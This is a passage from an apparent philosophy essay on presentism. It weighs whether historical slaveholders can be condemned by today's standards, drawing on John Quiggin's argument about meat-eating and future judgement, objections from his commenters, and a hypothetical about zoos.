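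Some societies also tried to keep such thoughts from spreading. In 1834 South Carolina made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and the next year a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets. Slaveholders who supported these actions can hardly claim that they had heard nothing against slavery. The 1834 law makes affected ignorance easy to prove in this case.

### Sparing the dead because we will be judged

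Hunt wrote that her students in Los Angeles would at first seize on the philosopher Hegel's contempt for Africa. They soon noticed that they were looking down on Hegel much as he had looked down on earlier ages, and that later students would have the same advantage over them. Many people go on to conclude that they should be gentle with the past. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Later people will probably condemn some of what we do, such as eating meat.
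2. We would not like them to judge us as we judge slaveholders.
3. So we should not judge slaveholders in that way either.

The Australian economist John Quiggin rejects this in *Presentism and veganism* (2023). He eats meat and has heard the arguments of vegans, but does not accept them because he thinks that animals on humane farms live well and, as Bentham also thought, do not know that they will die. He admits that he may be mistaken and that vegans may one day be the majority. If so, they will have as much right to condemn him as vegans have today. Being a man of his time will not excuse him, because if he is wrong about eating meat, he is already wrong today.

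His answer seems right about the reasoning. Thieves, like most people, would prefer not to be judged harshly, but nobody takes this as a reason to stop convicting them. To be consistent, people need only accept for themselves the rule they apply to the dead. A commenter on Quiggin's post was happy to accept it, and thought his descendants' moral improvement would be well worth being condemned by them.

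Another commenter objected that a moral rule should guide people while they are choosing. Nobody can follow standards that do not exist yet, so the fair rule is to judge people by the best standard available when they acted. But someone then has to decide which standard was best. In 1850 Americans could choose between the abolitionists' standard and the slaveholders', and anyone who now calls the abolitionists' standard better is making the kind of present judgement that the rule was meant to avoid.

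Quiggin also asks when the past is supposed to begin. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan were in office in the 1980s, and many of their supporters and opponents are still alive and arguing. It would be strange if criticism of Thatcher that was fair while she was in power became unfair later, although her conduct had not changed. Because generations overlap, there is no obvious cutoff year.

He allows exceptions. Nobody can think deeply about everything, so he would not condemn ordinary Confederate or Nazi soldiers for believing what everyone around them said. He would not criticise people for failing to support gay marriage when hardly anyone had thought of it. He finds world views before about 1600 so different from ours that he can hardly judge most issues from that time. These exceptions cover the great majority of people who have ever lived. He condemns people such as Calhoun, Jefferson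 and John Locke, who knew the case against slavery and promoted or profited from it anyway.

Rosen could agree that if Quiggin is wrong, he is wrong now, and still disagree about whether later vegans should blame him. Quiggin thinks that people who have heard the arguments have no excuse, whereas Rosen would excuse those who heard them and considered them carefully. Someone who sides with Rosen about meat must also excuse any slaveholder who read the abolitionists' pamphlets with an open mind. Someone who sides with Quiggin about Jefferson has to accept the risk that later generations will blame them in the same way.

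Ruth, who thinks zoos are permissible, is in this position too. If zoos are wrong, she can ask later generations to remember that nearly everyone she knew went to them, and that she thought about the question as well as she could. They may take this into account, particularly if she made the same allowance for others. She can't say that nobody objected, because her brother objected for years.
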